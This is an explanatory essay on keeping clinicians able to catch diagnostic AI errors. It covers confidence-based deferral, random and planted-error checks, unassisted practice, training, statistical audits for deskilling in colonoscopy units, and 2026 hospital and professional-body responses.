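A system can decide the cases it is confident about and send the rest to a person, who then has more time for each. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for choosing which cases to send. On past British mammograms, the method would have reduced false positives by 25% compared with the usual double reading, with no more missed cancers and 66% less work for clinicians. The researchers used radiologists' existing readings, so they couldn't observe how radiologists would behave if they saw only the difficult cases.

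Sending a person only the cases with the lowest confidence scores fails when a system is wrong with high confidence. Suppose software reads 10,000 X-rays and gets 200 wrong. The 2,000 results with the lowest confidence scores go to a radiologist, and these include 120 of the errors. The other 8,000 are used without review, and 80 of them, or 1%, are wrong. The hospital then buys a new scanner, which causes the software to misread 160 more X-rays with high confidence. The number of unreviewed errors rises to 240, but the radiologist's queue looks the same as before.

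To catch this, the hospital can also send the radiologist a random sample of the confident results. In a sample of 400, the radiologist would expect to find 4 errors before the new scanner and 12 after it. The sample also lets the radiologist keep seeing ordinary X-rays, which would otherwise disappear from their practice.

MASAI used a more cautious arrangement. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10 and one radiologist read each of the others, so no woman's result depended on the software alone.

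### Planted errors

People are bad at finding things they rarely see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in images resembling the contents of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Airport security partly remedies this problem with threat image projection, in which software occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, then notifies the screener that it was a test.

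A breast screening programme could do the same with AI. It would occasionally give a radiologist an old mammogram that shows a known cancer, with the software's mark removed, and reveal the cancer as soon as the radiologist signed the report. The radiologist would encounter apparent software misses more often, and the programme would measure how many the radiologist catches.

Each radiologist would see few planted misses. One who caught 15 of 20 in a year would have a measured rate of 75%, but the true rate could be from about 51% to 91%. The test is therefore better for evaluating a department than an individual. It also takes up reading time, and a hospital would need a reliable way to keep planted images out of real patients' records. Too many planted errors could teach radiologists to distrust software that is usually right.

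### Scheduled work without the aid

The most direct way to maintain a skill is to use it. Airlines can have pilots fly by hand in good weather, and in 2013 the FAA issued a safety alert encouraging them to do so. Similarly, a clinic could switch off its detection software one day a week.

The colonoscopy studies don't show whether such a schedule works. Doctors in both Poland and Japan alternated between working with and without the software, with different results. Neither study compared these doctors with doctors who used the software every time, which is the comparison a hospital needs.

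When doctors work without the software to maintain their skills, they miss more adenomas. At the American veterans' hospitals, detection devices raised the adenoma detection rate by about 5 percentage points. If a unit performs 2,000 colonoscopies a year and does a tenth of them without the software, about 10 patients a year would go home with no adenoma found when the software would have helped find one. Practice on recorded procedures would avoid this, though it wouldn't exercise the skill of steering the camera while searching.

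### Training

Letting people experience AI errors during training may work better than just telling them that AI can be wrong, which is what courses usually do. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to manage a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Some saw the aid fail during training, while others were only told that it could. Those who had seen failures checked the aid's advice more thoroughly afterwards. Experiencing failures reduced complacency, but some people still followed wrong advice.

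Pedersen and colleagues note that the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy recently published a curriculum for the safe and effective use of AI. Their own trial is a reason not to expect too much from instruction alone, because all 13 endoscopists had standard training in using the software beforehand, yet the experienced ones found no more polyps with it. Researchers could test whether the society's curriculum helps doctors catch the software's errors by randomly assigning some doctors to take it and then testing everyone with planted errors. They would need to test the doctors again months later, with the software off, to find out whether the curriculum protects skill.

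Mitchell and colleagues suggest teaching supervisors to recognise their own fatigue and rotating them before their attention fades. Rotation is easy to arrange in a large department, but a small clinic may have only one person who can do the job.

### What researchers have measured

Most experiments measure whether people accept a wrong answer today. Few measure whether they can still do the task without help later.

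| Measure | Effect on errors | Effect on unassisted skill |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | People accepted less wrong advice in a laboratory task | No learning in a short experiment with beginners |
| Prompts to think | Inconsistent | Not measured |
| Explanations | Mixed, and sometimes made wrong advice more convincing | Beginners learned only when no recommendation came with the explanation |
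| Colleagues' reasons | Not measured | Not measured |
| Sending only uncertain cases | Fewer false positives on past mammograms | Not measured |
| Planted errors | Volunteers missed fewer targets when targets were common | Not measured |
| Scheduled work without the aid | Not measured | Unassisted detection fell in Poland and held steady in Japan |
| Experience of failures in training | People checked more, but some still made errors | Not measured |

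A measure that prevents errors can also weaken skill, and the reverse is true. Sending only uncertain cases to people might prevent errors but give them less practice. Days without AI assistance might preserve skill but leave more patients with undetected growths. A hospital that adopts either measure therefore has to decide whether it is trying to prevent errors or preserve skill.

### Auditing a colonoscopy unit

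A hospital can also check for deskilling directly by comparing unassisted results from two periods. Let *p₁* be the detection rate in the earlier period and *p₂* the rate in the later one. The number of unassisted procedures needed in each period is approximately

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

With 7.84 as the multiplier, the audit has an 80% chance of detecting a real change at the usual 5% significance level. For a fall from 28% to 22%, roughly what was seen in Poland, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.2016 + 0.1716) ÷ 0.0036, or about 810 procedures in each period. An audit should aim for somewhat more, because doctors and their patients vary.

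A unit with ten endoscopists can manage this if each does 81 unassisted procedures in each period. But if the software raises detection by 5 percentage points, 810 procedures without it would find adenomas in about 40 fewer people, so a unit shouldn't switch it off just for an audit. The unit can avoid this loss in the first period by collecting that period's data before it installs the software.

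The same audit is hardly possible for one doctor, because someone who did 300 unassisted colonoscopies a year would need almost three years for each period. With 100 procedures in each period, the audit would reliably detect only a drop as large as one from 28% to about 12%. In the Norwegian trial, the number of colonoscopies one doctor performed in a single phase ranged from 14 to 325.

The required sample size is easy to underestimate. Pedersen and colleagues planned for 688 colonoscopies per phase in each experience group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 35%. The formula above gives about 1,370. With 688, the chance of detecting that rise in a group would be only about even.

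A significant fall in the audit wouldn't prove deskilling, because the patients may have changed or the doctors may be trying less hard. The unit could follow up by testing each doctor on recorded colonoscopies, as suggested earlier. If each test contained 100 polyps and a doctor's success rate had fallen from 80% to 60%, the results would show a significant drop nearly nine times in ten. The second test would need new recordings of equal difficulty.

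### What hospitals were doing in 2026

The American Hospital Association's *How to Safely Use AI for Diagnosis* (2026) reports that ECRI, a non-profit research organisation, put the "AI diagnostic dilemma" at the top of its annual list of patient safety concerns. ECRI holds that AI can support diagnosis but should not replace clinical judgement.

At the end of October, *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reported that hospitals were introducing safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that Banner Health scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees, and that its president of academic delivery warned that AI may be quietly eroding clinical skills. Only testing physicians with the software off can show whether such safeguards preserve their skills and judgement.

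Other managers doubted that human checking could work on a large scale. Becker's Hospital Review's *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge* quotes Sri Adusumalli of Penn Medicine, who said that people are "terrible at vigilance" over algorithms and that there aren't enough people to do it anyway. Michael Pfeffer of Stanford Health Care said it was neither feasible nor necessary to keep a human in the loop every time, since doctors won't check every summary and citation an AI produces. He thought people mattered most where someone has to act, such as by giving fluids to a patient who is getting worse.

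Professional bodies were also deciding which skills to keep. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* describes guidance in which the American Medical Association and the Digital Medicine Society ask physicians to help define which areas of practice must remain under physician oversight. The guidance isn't meant to preserve every task physicians do today.

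The same article reports a contrary view published in the medical journal JAMA. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, with the investor Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla, who runs the health company Curai, argued that AI alone will probably provide better care in cognitive tasks than physicians with or without AI. They expect the gap to widen, partly because AI will deskill physicians. The Khoslas have a commercial interest in this outcome, though that doesn't make the prediction wrong. The prediction could partly fulfil itself, because hospitals that believe it have less reason to pay for the practice that keeps physicians skilled.
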